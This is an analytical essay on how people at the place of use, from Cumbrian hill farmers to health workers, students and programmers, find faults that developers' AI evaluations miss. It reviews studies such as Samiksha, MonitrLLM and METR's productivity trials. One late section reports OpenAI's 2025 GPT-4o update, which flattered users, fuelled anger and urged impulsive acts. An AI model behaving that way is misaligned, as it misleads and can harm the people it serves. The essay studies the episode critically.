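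Two of the farmers' claims could be mistaken for predictions of a long ban. Farmers accused the scientists of having known all along that the high levels would last, but they said this after the event, and it was about what the government was hiding. Several also believed that caesium from 1957 was still in the hills, which implies that it persists there for decades. Someone could have used this belief to predict a long ban, but the paper doesn't show that anyone did. One farmer offered a theory that was "probably as good as anyone else's", which was that nobody knew, and he thought the scientists should have kept quiet and waited.

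Only scientists claimed to have seen the problem coming. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known how long the contamination would last and had warned the government, but that a physicist's way of thinking dominated the official advice. They said this afterwards, and Wynne does not reproduce any warning. He calls the question of who knew what "extremely complex" and leaves it to further research. If the ecologists' account is true, the ministry could have corrected its forecast by listening to other qualified scientists.

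A local campaign group, Cumbrians Opposed to a Radioactive Environment, made a complaint that was easier to check. It told the Commons committee that the National Radiological Protection Board had issued emergency reference levels for radioactivity in the environment a month before the accident and had left out sheep meat. People could notice that omission without understanding the chemistry of peat, though it helped to live in a sheep-farming area.

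### Experts without certificates

The most influential attempt to classify the farmers' knowledge is *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the Cardiff sociologists Collins and Evans. They argued that the farmers were full experts who merely lacked certificates. In their view, Cumbria had two small groups of specialists, only one of which was officially recognized. They dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert, and because they think it encourages people to believe that expertise is spread through the whole public.

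Sociologists had shown that people outside science can contribute to technical decisions, but had not explained where this stops. Collins and Evans proposed setting the limit by asking who has relevant experience. This test would include a hill farmer in a discussion of sheep on the fells but exclude a physicist from another specialism.

Collins and Evans distinguish two levels of skill. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough to discuss the field well with the people who work in it, but not to do the work. They took the distinction from their own field, where sociologists who study physicists often learn to talk about the physics intelligently but hardly ever contribute to it.

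They then propose three theses about how two groups of experts can combine what they know. Only one group needs interactional expertise in the other's field. Only the group with that expertise can take responsibility for combining the knowledge. The other group should have a representative who understands enough of both fields to make sure this is done with integrity.

In the bentonite trial, the scientists were responsible for learning enough about hill sheep to understand why fences mattered. The farmers did not need to learn any radiochemistry. Collins and Evans suggest that the farmers might have done better with a go-between, such as a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself. AIDS activists in San Francisco had no go-between and taught themselves the language of clinical trials, after which researchers began to take notice of them.

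The idea of a representative is slightly at odds with Collins and Evans's claim that an owner can appoint a solicitor to look after an interest, but nobody can exercise a skill on someone else's behalf. A go-between could have told the scientists that fenced sheep waste away. But if the scientists had then proposed larger plots, or fewer sheep in each, the go-between would have had to go back and ask the farmers.

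Collins and Evans also distinguish expertise from rights. They imagine that London financiers buy the farms just before the accident and keep the farmers on as managers. The financiers now own the sheep and have a right to be heard about them, but they know nothing that would improve the experiment, because all the expertise stays with the farmers.

Collins and Evans's test can also exclude people. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone still unconvinced would never be convinced. But the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon under the flask, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Other experts pointed out that the wheels could have dug into the ground and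 made the impact worse, and the rails could have pierced the flask. Very few viewers could have known to check for wheels and rails. Collins and Evans conclude that a smaller group of judges, including experts from environmental groups, would have reached a better verdict than the television audience.

Their account of Cumbria goes too far in crediting the farmers with long experience of "sheep exposed to radioactive waste" on the grounds that Sellafield had been there since soon after the Second World War. The farmers were experts on sheep and had kept them on slightly radioactive land near the nuclear plant for decades. But people learn from experience when they can see the results, and until 1986 no one was telling the farmers how much caesium was in the grass or the meat.

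The farmers' suspicion of Sellafield fits better under another of Collins and Evans's categories, "discrimination", which is the ability to judge a technical claim by what one knows of the people making it. After 1957 the farmers had good reason to distrust confident statements about the plant, and the claim that isotope measurements ruled it out as the source of the contamination did turn out to be too confident. People can use discrimination to decide when to doubt an answer, but not to work out the right one.

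### The choice of questions

Wynne rejected this whole reading of his work in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and returned to the argument in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008). He wrote that he had never been mainly interested in how much expertise the farmers had. He argued that people often disagree with official scientists because they are worried about something the scientists have not considered. Officials usually decide which questions and concerns count as the issue before anyone else is involved, and he objects to this framing.

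Genetically modified crops are one of Wynne's examples. Regulators treated them as a question of risk to health and the environment. When they later accepted that people also had ethical objections, they treated the worry about "playing God" as a private matter that shoppers could settle by reading the label. People also worried that institutions exaggerate their control over the technology, and regulators handed that worry back to risk assessors, who worked for those institutions. According to Wynne, regulators ignored whether the crops would bring any benefit.

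Wynne agrees that scientists know more than other people about technical questions in their own fields, and denies ever saying that the public knows better. He argues that every citizen is entitled to help decide what the questions are. Collins and Evans would not deny citizens that say, but they treat it as part of politics, separate from the technical discussion. Wynne thinks this separation fails in practice, because the questions have already been chosen by the time scientists give advice, and governments present both the choice of questions and the answers as science.

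Collins and Evans disagree with Wynne mainly on this point, and the Cumbrian evidence does not all favour one side. In the bentonite trial, the farmers and the scientists both wanted to know whether the mineral would reduce the caesium in sheep, and the farmers knew something that would have improved the test. Collins and Evans describe this case very well, though Wynne had already called what the farmers said about the trial "valid and useful specialist knowledge" in his 1992 paper.

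The Sellafield dispute fits Wynne's account better, because no amount of expertise about sheep would have made the ministry treat the farmers' question as relevant. The ministry wanted to know when contamination in lamb would fall below 1,000 Bq/kg. Many farmers wanted to know what had been in the hills before Chernobyl, and they wanted readings from the fell tops. The ministry first sent them to a document that contained only measurements taken after Chernobyl, and then to earlier figures from the coastal lowlands.

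Their question was also relevant to the ministry's. If scientists had spent the years after the 1957 fire tracking its caesium through the peat, grass and sheep, they would have learned how long caesium stays available to plants there, which the three-week forecast got wrong. Wynne makes this point in passing, but it deserves more attention because it suggests that the choice of research questions can determine which facts are available in an emergency.

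### Whether only the farmers were self-critical

The 1992 paper makes the farmers seem thoughtful about the limits of their knowledge and the scientists incapable of such thought. Durant (2008) objected to this contrast in *Accounting for expertise*. He argued that researchers on science and the public had rejected one divide, in which only experts understand, but replaced it with another, in which only the public is reflexive, meaning that it examines its own assumptions and position.

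Wynne answered that he had never meant this as a fixed difference between two kinds of people. He had suggested in an earlier footnote that people become less reflexive as they gain power, and he stands by that. A scientist who speaks for a ministry has less need to question herself in public than a farmer who depends on the ministry's decision. He adds that scientists doing research criticise one another all the time. He also describes a farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield. The farmer's friends who farmed further away blamed the plant, but he saw that agreeing with them might threaten it, and his family and neighbours relied on it. He talked openly about being caught between the two groups.

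The answer is reasonable within limits, but the 1992 study's evidence was poorly suited to the comparison. Wynne quotes what farmers said in private interviews, and acknowledges that they rarely voiced such doubts in public. He judges the scientists mainly by their public statements, and admits that he does not know what they thought in private. His notes also mention scientists at Merlewood, an ecology laboratory in south Cumbria, whom farmers found more open about uncertainty than government or industry scientists. The Merlewood scientists are hard to fit into a simple contrast between experts and the public. They fit Wynne's later explanation more easily, because they were not defending the official position.

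### What each reading asks of an AI developer

If Collins and Evans are right about the case, an AI developer should find the people with relevant experience before it designs its tests. For the housing charity that uses a model to rank requests for help, these people are the caseworkers. They might know that the people in the most danger often write the shortest messages, or leave out the worst details because someone else in the house reads their post. An evaluation built on full, clear messages would miss this, much as Google's test on clear photographs missed what happened in the Thai clinics.

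The caseworkers would not have to learn how language models work. The developer would need staff who can follow a conversation about housing well enough to notice when a caseworker has found a fault in the test. The developer should also ask caseworkers early. The farmers objected while the scientists could still have added a group of unfenced sheep, and a few weeks later it would have been too late. Caseworkers know about housing and the people who need it, but unless someone shows them how the model ranks a large number of cases, they will know no more about how it behaves than the farmers knew about caesium.

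On Wynne's reading, an applicant for housing may have no expertise and still be entitled to ask why the charity is ranking people by machine, what happens to those at the bottom of the list, or whether anyone can appeal. A developer could hire a hundred caseworkers as testers and never hear these questions, because it would have hired them to help with a test it had already chosen. The charity would have to answer some of the questions, because it decides how to use the model. Others are for the developer, which decides what harms to test for, how many errors are acceptable and whether to sell the model for this kind of work.

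Sharing those decisions would take more work than consulting experts, and experts would still be needed. Applicants could not have told the developer how the model handles short messages, just as the farmers could not have worked out the chemistry of peat. But applicants might well ask what happened to the people the model ranked last. To answer, someone would have to keep track of those people after the charity turned them away, because that record, like readings from the fells before 1986, could not be collected later.

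## What people at the place of use find that developers' tests miss

Real organisations are already in the same position as the invented housing charity. In 2025 researchers asked five health organisations in India, four of which ran chatbots, what a good test of a health chatbot should contain. The organisations work closely with local communities and know what patients and health workers ask.

### Health questions in three Indian languages

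*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called Samiksha, a word of Sanskrit origin that means careful analysis. Microsoft Research India carried it out with the Collective Intelligence Project, an American organisation that tries to involve the public in decisions about AI, and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people to produce data for AI systems.

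In the first of the project's three phases, two researchers interviewed a representative of each health organisation about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. They had planned to collect model questions and answers, but the organisations were unpaid and could not spare the time. The researchers held open conversations instead and sorted their notes into eight topics, including maternal health, care of older people and how to get treatment.

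In the second phase, Karya recruited 15 workers, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, to write questions on these topics. One Hindi speaker asked what a family should do when the older women at home say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A medical exam might include a question about when breastfeeding should start, but this family also has to decide whom to obey. The workers wrote 810 questions at 10 rupees each, or about £70 in all.

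In the third phase, three language models answered every question in the language the worker had used. The models were Sarvam-M from an Indian company, Qwen3 from China, and Llama 3.1 from Meta. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, then rated whether each answer was clear, helpful, accurate, and complete without being wordy. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for each quality and explained each choice in a voice note. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the one they preferred.

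Two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the same answers on the same four criteria. AI developers often use models as judges because human raters are slow and expensive. These two judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the human ratings were lower and more varied. Answer by answer, the correlation between the AI and human ratings was only about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between the two AI judges was about 0.40.

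### What the weak correlation shows

Hamna and colleagues conclude that the native speakers caught missing information, weak language and subtle factual errors that the AI judges overlooked. This is plausible for language, which native speakers are well placed to judge, but the study cannot show that the speakers were right about the facts. The researchers wrote no reference answers, partly because experts' time is expensive and partly because they thought many questions had no single correct answer. Raters therefore judged accuracy by "general perception", meaning whether the answer seemed trustworthy and correct, and several said this was difficult.

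On the breastfeeding question, a rater who trusted doctors over older relatives could easily have marked a correct answer as wrong. Standard medical advice is to start within an hour of birth, so the older women were right unless the hospital had a particular reason to wait.

Hamna and colleagues also do not report how often two human raters agreed about the same answer. They treat the wide spread of human ratings as a sign of finer judgement, but careless or inconsistent raters would produce a wide spread too. Noise of this kind lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

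observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rₕ × Rₐ)

Rₕ is the reliability of the human ratings (how closely two people's ratings of the same answers would match), and Rₐ is the same for the AI judge. The table shows the true correlation that would produce an observed correlation of 0.13, assuming the AI judge is very consistent (Rₐ = 0.9).

| Reliability of the human ratings (assumed) | True correlation between human and AI ratings |
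|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 |

The disagreement between the native speakers and the AI judges is probably real. The human ratings would have to be almost pure noise to hide close agreement between the two groups. Even if the human raters were quite unreliable, the two groups were mostly responding to different things. The AI judges' habit of giving full marks can't explain all of the gap either, because both judges had that habit and still agreed better with each other than with the native speakers. Only a panel of doctors rating some of the same answers could show who was right about the medicine.

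The paired comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers told people to follow their personal preference but told the AI judges to weigh accuracy, completeness and safety. People preferred Qwen3's answers overall, and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's. Sarvam-M, which the researchers had included as a judge partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, also preferred Qwen3's. People and both AI judges put Llama last. An organisation could have relied on either AI judge to avoid the worst of the three models, but not to find out whether the best was good enough.

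### What the test left out

Samiksha left out some of what the health organisations knew. They said a chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave things out of their first message. The Oxford experiment with symptom scenarios found the same thing. But Samiksha tested one question and one answer at a time, so none of its four criteria covers whether a model asks follow-up questions.

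The workers also translated 260 real questions from the logs of a working chatbot into all three languages. The researchers left these out of the ratings because many depended on earlier messages, or named medicines and government schemes that would mean little elsewhere. One person had asked how to take "the shadow pill", probably a literal translation of Chhaya, a contraceptive pill that the Indian government distributes. A model that did not know the name would have had trouble answering. Google's test on Thai eye photographs had a similar gap.

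The workers' invented questions were more detailed than the real ones and often less urgent. The researchers' examples also influenced the questions. After seeing one about a snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. Samiksha is therefore better evidence of how native speakers judge answers than of what patients ask.

### Satisfied students who did not get what they wanted

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked people about their own conversations instead. They built a browser extension that gives ChatGPT users a short form. After a conversation, the user describes it, states its purpose, says how it went, rates it from 1 to 5 and pastes in a link to the transcript. The researchers can then read the transcript knowing what the person wanted, which a developer usually has to guess.

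Twenty-six students at a university in the north-eastern United States tried the extension for two weeks and sent in 206 reports. The researchers could retrieve the transcripts for 194 of them, from 25 students. Two researchers read every transcript and counted a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that they had not got what they wanted.

The students gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, even though 45 of the 194 conversations, about 23 per cent, had failed. The average was high because most conversations succeeded, with an average of 4.54, and the failed ones still averaged 3.02. About a fifth of the conversations were rated 3 or lower, so a developer who looked at the spread of ratings could have suspected a problem of roughly this size without any notes.

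The notes were more useful for explaining what had gone wrong and for finding problems in conversations that students had rated well. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation a 4, and wrote that the answers had been inaccurate about 10 per cent of the time. In 15 of the 45 failures, the model misunderstood the student's request. In another 10, repeated attempts produced nothing usable. Seven involved factual errors, which is surely an undercount, because students could report only the errors they noticed. One student had asked for 25 reputable sources and found four of them useful. In 11 failures, the cause was unclear even from the notes.

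Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for those with a single question. Ojewale and colleagues treat a long conversation as a sign of difficulty, which is a useful warning to companies that count long conversations as successes. But the comparison does not show that length causes failure. Students who got a good answer at once had no reason to continue, and some tasks, such as fixing computer code, take more messages however good the model is.

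The students chose which conversations to report, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so 23 per cent is not ChatGPT's general failure rate, even for this group. The researchers also wrote the form and the list of failure types themselves. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with their aim of measuring success by a community's own standards, and suggest that future users of the tool help design the form.

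### Turning a worry into a measurement

A hospital manager might worry that staff trust an AI system too much, but no one can test that worry as it stands. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning such a worry into a measurement. Its example is an imaginary rail company that wants AI to rank applicants for rail operations controller jobs and a chatbot to answer recruiters' questions about each applicant.

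Evaluators begin by collecting the company's documents and talking to the people involved, since written policies seldom mention informal habits and time pressure. Someone asks whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing their skills. The evaluators call this concern over-reliance, define it, and describe how it might come about. Recruiters who are short of time might get used to trusting whoever the tool ranks highest. The evaluators then list signs they can observe, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application. Finally, they decide which of these they can study on a computer and which they have to observe at work, and put everything in a document called a context brief.

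Holmes and colleagues say that the process should include people who stand to lose from the system. Yet their sample brief lists recruiters, a hiring manager and an operations representative as the people with a stake, and leaves out the applicants. They also allow a language model to replace interviews when access to people is limited, although they say unwritten knowledge usually has to come directly from people. An organisation in a hurry could produce a convincing brief without learning anything new from the people the system affects.

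The context brief is also the first stage of CIRCLE, a six-stage process named after the initials of its stages. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a 2026 conference, illustrates the process with a chatbot in schools.

| Stage | What happens in the school example | Document it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Teachers and school leaders worry about relying on the chatbot too much, and evaluators define this as letting it replace their own judgement | Context brief |
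| Identify | Evaluators choose behaviour that would reveal it, such as teachers reviewing less of the material | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Teachers from different schools use the chatbot in trials, while automated tests run alongside | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Evaluators count how often teachers check AI-written quizzes, and compare this with pupils' results and the chatbot transcripts | Findings report |
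| Learn | Evaluators discuss the results with the people who took part and those who must act on them | Insights brief |
| Extend | Schools watch for later changes in how people use the chatbot and what pupils learn | Monitoring plan |

The count of quiz checks shows how a measurement can fail to capture the original worry. A teacher who stops checking quizzes that are nearly always correct may be using time sensibly. Evaluators would also need to know how many mistakes reached the pupils, and whether the teacher could still write a good quiz without help. The teachers who raised the concern could point this out, provided the evaluators showed them the proposed measure before the trial.

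Few schools could run all six stages alone. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, therefore plan a shared testing service called the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, or FRAME, at Virginia State University. Large panels of people would carry out realistic tasks online with a commercial AI system and report where they used its answers, worked around them or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks on the same system, and the difference between the two sets of results would show how much a test without people misses. FRAME would then publish figures on, for example, how much people use a system, how much rework it causes and whether some groups have to work harder to get the same result.

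FRAME plans to recreate workplaces online, with nurses or civil servants on the panel where needed, so that organisations do not have to share private data. This would make results easier to compare between organisations. But a recreated clinic will have poor lighting and a slow connection only if someone tells the designers to include them. Organisations would also pay FRAME to study their questions. Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors would not control the methods or what FRAME publishes, but an organisation that could not pay might never have its question studied.

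None of these three papers reports a trial. The rail company and the school are illustrations, and FRAME's paper describes a service that its founders are still building. Reva Schwartz is an author of all three, so they come from one research programme, not from three groups that reached the same conclusion independently. Samiksha and MonitrLLM are much less complete as methods, but people have used them.

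### Survivors whom developers rarely meet

Developers may value local knowledge and still not collect it. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, build or oversee AI systems used to combat human trafficking. Some worked with the police, and others worked in companies, research or survivor support. The interviewees agreed that survivors' experience was important, but few described working with survivors directly.

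The interviewees mostly attributed this to a lack of time, money or authority. One was developing a way to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but the fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts. A researcher whose team did meet the workers it was designing for credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute. An adviser to charities said more bluntly that the real customer of a charity's project is the donor, not the person it is meant to help.

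Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed no survivors, relied on developers' accounts of their work without observing it, and do not say how many interviewees had worked with survivors. Still, most interviewees had chosen to work on exploitation, so indifference is an unlikely explanation for them. Samiksha's researchers faced the same shortage because the health organisations, though willing to help, had only a few hours to give.

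### Questions, conditions and standards

People at the place of use can add questions, test conditions and standards of success that developers left out. The Cumbrian farmers added all three when they asked what had been in the hills before 1986, warned that fell sheep would not thrive behind fences, and judged advice by whether it left them with lambs fit to sell.

The clearest example of a missing question comes from Togo, where the government used mobile phone records and machine learning to decide who should receive cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. Experts on such schemes worried about surveillance, consent and whether people could be identified from anonymous records. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) reports that rural residents worried about what their spouse, the rest of their household or their village might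 find out. A privacy test that checked only for leaks to strangers would miss these risks.

The residents' answer depended on how the researchers asked. At first the researchers asked them to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then used pictures and stories to explain what phone records contain, and people had a lot to say when asked how they would feel if their spouse or the government saw theirs. Kahn and Kohli only summarise this fieldwork, without saying how many people raised each concern, and it was about phone records, not chatbots. But it suggests that a developer who consults local people and learns nothing may have asked the wrong question.

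The best example of conditions that tests miss is a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, whose organisation developed it with survivors of exploitation, assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not record internet addresses, clears a conversation after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. A test of the chatbot's answers would not reveal the need for any of this, because every answer could be correct and the user could still be in danger if someone else read the conversation.

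People who know the same field well still disagree about what counts as success. One health organisation in the Samiksha project wanted answers to be reassuring, even slightly optimistic, as long as they sent the person to a nearby clinic. Another wanted all the facts, with references. Community health workers preferred short answers, and patients longer ones. In the work against trafficking, the chatbot's developers saw traceable data as a danger to victims, while an investigator saw it as a way to find them. More evaluation would not settle these disagreements, because someone has to decide whose standard applies. Local people can also be wrong or have interests of their own.

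| What people at the place of use added | Source | Kind of addition | Mainly safety or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or neighbours might see private data | Kahn and Kohli | Question | Safety |
| A family has to choose between older relatives and doctors | Hamna and colleagues | Question | Both |
| First messages leave out important details | Hamna and colleagues | Condition | Both |
| An abuser may be watching the screen | Do-Ngoc and Carmel | Condition | Safety |
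| Health workers and patients want answers of different lengths | Hamna and colleagues | Standard | Quality |
| A user can be fairly satisfied with an unreliable answer | Ojewale and colleagues | Standard | Quality |

We can be less sure that developers' own tests had missed all this. Hamna and colleagues compared native speakers' judgments with those of AI judges, not with the developers' existing results. Ojewale and colleagues did not check whether OpenAI knew that ChatGPT misunderstands students or invents sources, and it very likely did. To show that local evaluators find something new, researchers would have to have them and the developer test the same system, then compare the faults each found.

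The quantitative evidence is also mostly about quality. Samiksha's human raters had no separate criterion for safety, and Hamna and colleagues recommend that experts judge safety and accuracy in future. Most of the students' failures wasted their time without putting anyone at risk. But a poor answer can also be unsafe. One Samiksha question came from someone with diabetes who did not want to take medicine, and an incomplete answer to it could do serious harm. Neither study reports how often an answer would have hurt someone.

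Both studies were poorly suited to finding this out. Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit sensitive or private conversations, which protected the students but excluded many of the conversations in which a chatbot could do the most damage. Serious failures may also be too rare to show up in a small study. If one conversation in a thousand went dangerously wrong, there would be an 82 per cent chance of finding none in 194 reports. A developer with millions of conversations is much better able to count such failures, if it can recognise them.

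In the two clearest safety findings, from Togo and from the chatbot for exploited people, someone who knew the users' lives described a danger that a transcript would not show. Neither finding depended on counting. One person can be enough to report such a danger, but it takes a separate study to find out how common it is.

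## When people at the place of use are wrong or have their own interests

Someone who reports that an abuser may be watching the screen is describing circumstances they know. Their judgment of how well an AI system performs is less reliable, because people can work with a system every day without learning how good it is. The Cumbrian farmers lived close to both their sheep and Sellafield, but they were much more reliable about the sheep than about the nuclear site.

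### When experience teaches

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out where they agreed. Intuition is reliable only if the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the person has practised for a long time with good feedback. In practice, the feedback has to be quick, clear and repeated, and about something that stays much the same.

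Hill farming largely meets these conditions. A farmer who puts lambs on poor grass sees them get thinner within weeks, and can see it happen again the next year with similar sheep on the same hill. Farmers find it harder to learn from some decisions, such as a change in breeding, because the results take years to show and a hard winter can hide them. AI use meets the conditions in some tasks but falls far short of them in others.

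| What the person is judging | How soon they find out | How clear the result is | Whether the thing stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer: whether lambs thrive on a pasture | Weeks | Clear | Mostly |
| A programmer: whether AI-written code runs | Minutes | Usually clear | Until the model changes |
| A programmer: whether AI saved time | Never directly | Unclear | Until the model changes |
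| A patient: whether a chatbot's advice was right | Days, or never | Often unclear | Until the model changes |
| A housing caseworker: whether a model ranked applicants well | Months, or never | Unclear unless someone follows up those ranked low | Until the model changes |

Even where feedback is good, one person will seldom meet a rare failure.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

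Programmers have better feedback than most people who use AI, because they often see for themselves when their code fails. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether programmers could also tell how much time AI saved them (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

They paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on software they already helped maintain. On average, each had contributed to the project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7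 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. But over 246 tasks, AI had increased their time by 19 per cent. The researchers also asked specialists in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and their forecasts were even further off, at savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Becker and colleagues report a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The programmers could do this because they had done many long and short tasks before. But they had never done the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't directly see what difference AI made.

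The researchers calculated the slowdown from the programmers' own records of how long they had worked. The evidence was therefore in figures the programmers had written down, but no one could have seen it in their own share. Suppose that about two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice the typical time. For a 19 per cent difference to be twice its standard error, a common test of whether a result is more than chance, the number of tasks needed with AI, and again without it, is

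n = 2 × (2 ln 2 / ln 1.19)² ≈ 127

That makes about 250 tasks. At two hours each, one programmer would need about three months of full-time work, tossing a coin before every task, and the model might well change in that time. The programmers in the trial completed about 15 tasks each.

Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI, and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

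The slowdown may not have applied to other programmers, even in early 2025. These 16 knew their software unusually well, so AI had less to add, and Becker and colleagues say AI could have helped a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. The slowdown's confidence interval was 2 to 39 per cent, which barely excluded zero. The finding that the programmers misjudged AI's help is better supported, because even a 2 per cent slowdown is 22 points away from what they believed.

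### Newer tools

The 19 per cent figure does not measure the effect of today's AI tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new programmers an estimated 4 per cent less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

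METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

METR concludes that the trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and so understated the gain. This is plausible, but it depends on programmers knowing which tasks those are, and in the first trial they were wrong about whether AI saved them time at all.

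Later evidence points more firmly to real gains. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Those who adopted AI coding agents in early 2026 completed about 24 per cent more pull requests (changes accepted into shared software) than they otherwise would have. Microsoft owns one of the two tools studied, and an accepted change may not be worth much, but the estimate comes from work records rather than impressions.

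Models have also improved since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. Both groups had AI, so the pilot measured the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI.

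People's estimates remain much higher than most of these measurements. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. When asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

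Programmers who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI saved them time may well be right to believe it now. If they are, it is because the tools improved, which is no reason to trust their estimates of how much time they save.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, approval from users helped to mislead OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

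OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more like those that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

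Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training then makes the model more flattering.

Before release, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which was designed to track sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time talking with each new model, and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. Several were worried about its tone and style, but none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI gave the figures more weight than the testers' unease and released the model.

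The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and has since admitted that the release was "the wrong call".

Users' approval was a poor guide because they pressed thumbs-up just after reading the reply. If the reply encouraged them to quit a job or send an angry message, the consequences came later and the button didn't record them. The feedback was quick, clear and plentiful, but it mostly measured how pleasant the reply was to read. Satisfaction similarly hid failure among the students Ojewale and colleagues studied.

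User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. Before release, OpenAI had mostly looked at totals from a small group, such as how many people pressed each button or preferred the new version. After release, far more people were using the model, and anyone who disliked it could explain why.

The testers were better placed to learn than most users because they had become familiar with a series of models. But they were OpenAI's own staff, not deployers. The episode therefore supports listening to people with experience of the models, but shows little about what a hospital or a charity would have noticed. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that happened often, a rule to stop every release that felt wrong would have blocked many good ones.

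### When the deployer gains from the error

The programmers and the ChatGPT users had no reason to want a bad system, but other people at the place of use may benefit from one, even if they mean no harm. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites the analytics company Faros AI's data on 22,000 programmers. Individual gains had lasted into May 2026, but code review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster. A programmer could honestly report that AI was a great help while colleagues dealt with the resulting problems.

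The conflict is greater when the deployer has power over the people affected. When a system wrongly refuses a claim and the customer doesn't appeal, the insurer keeps the money and may never learn of the error. An employer that uses a model to reject applicants immediately saves its recruiters' time, but will probably never learn how good the rejected applicants were.

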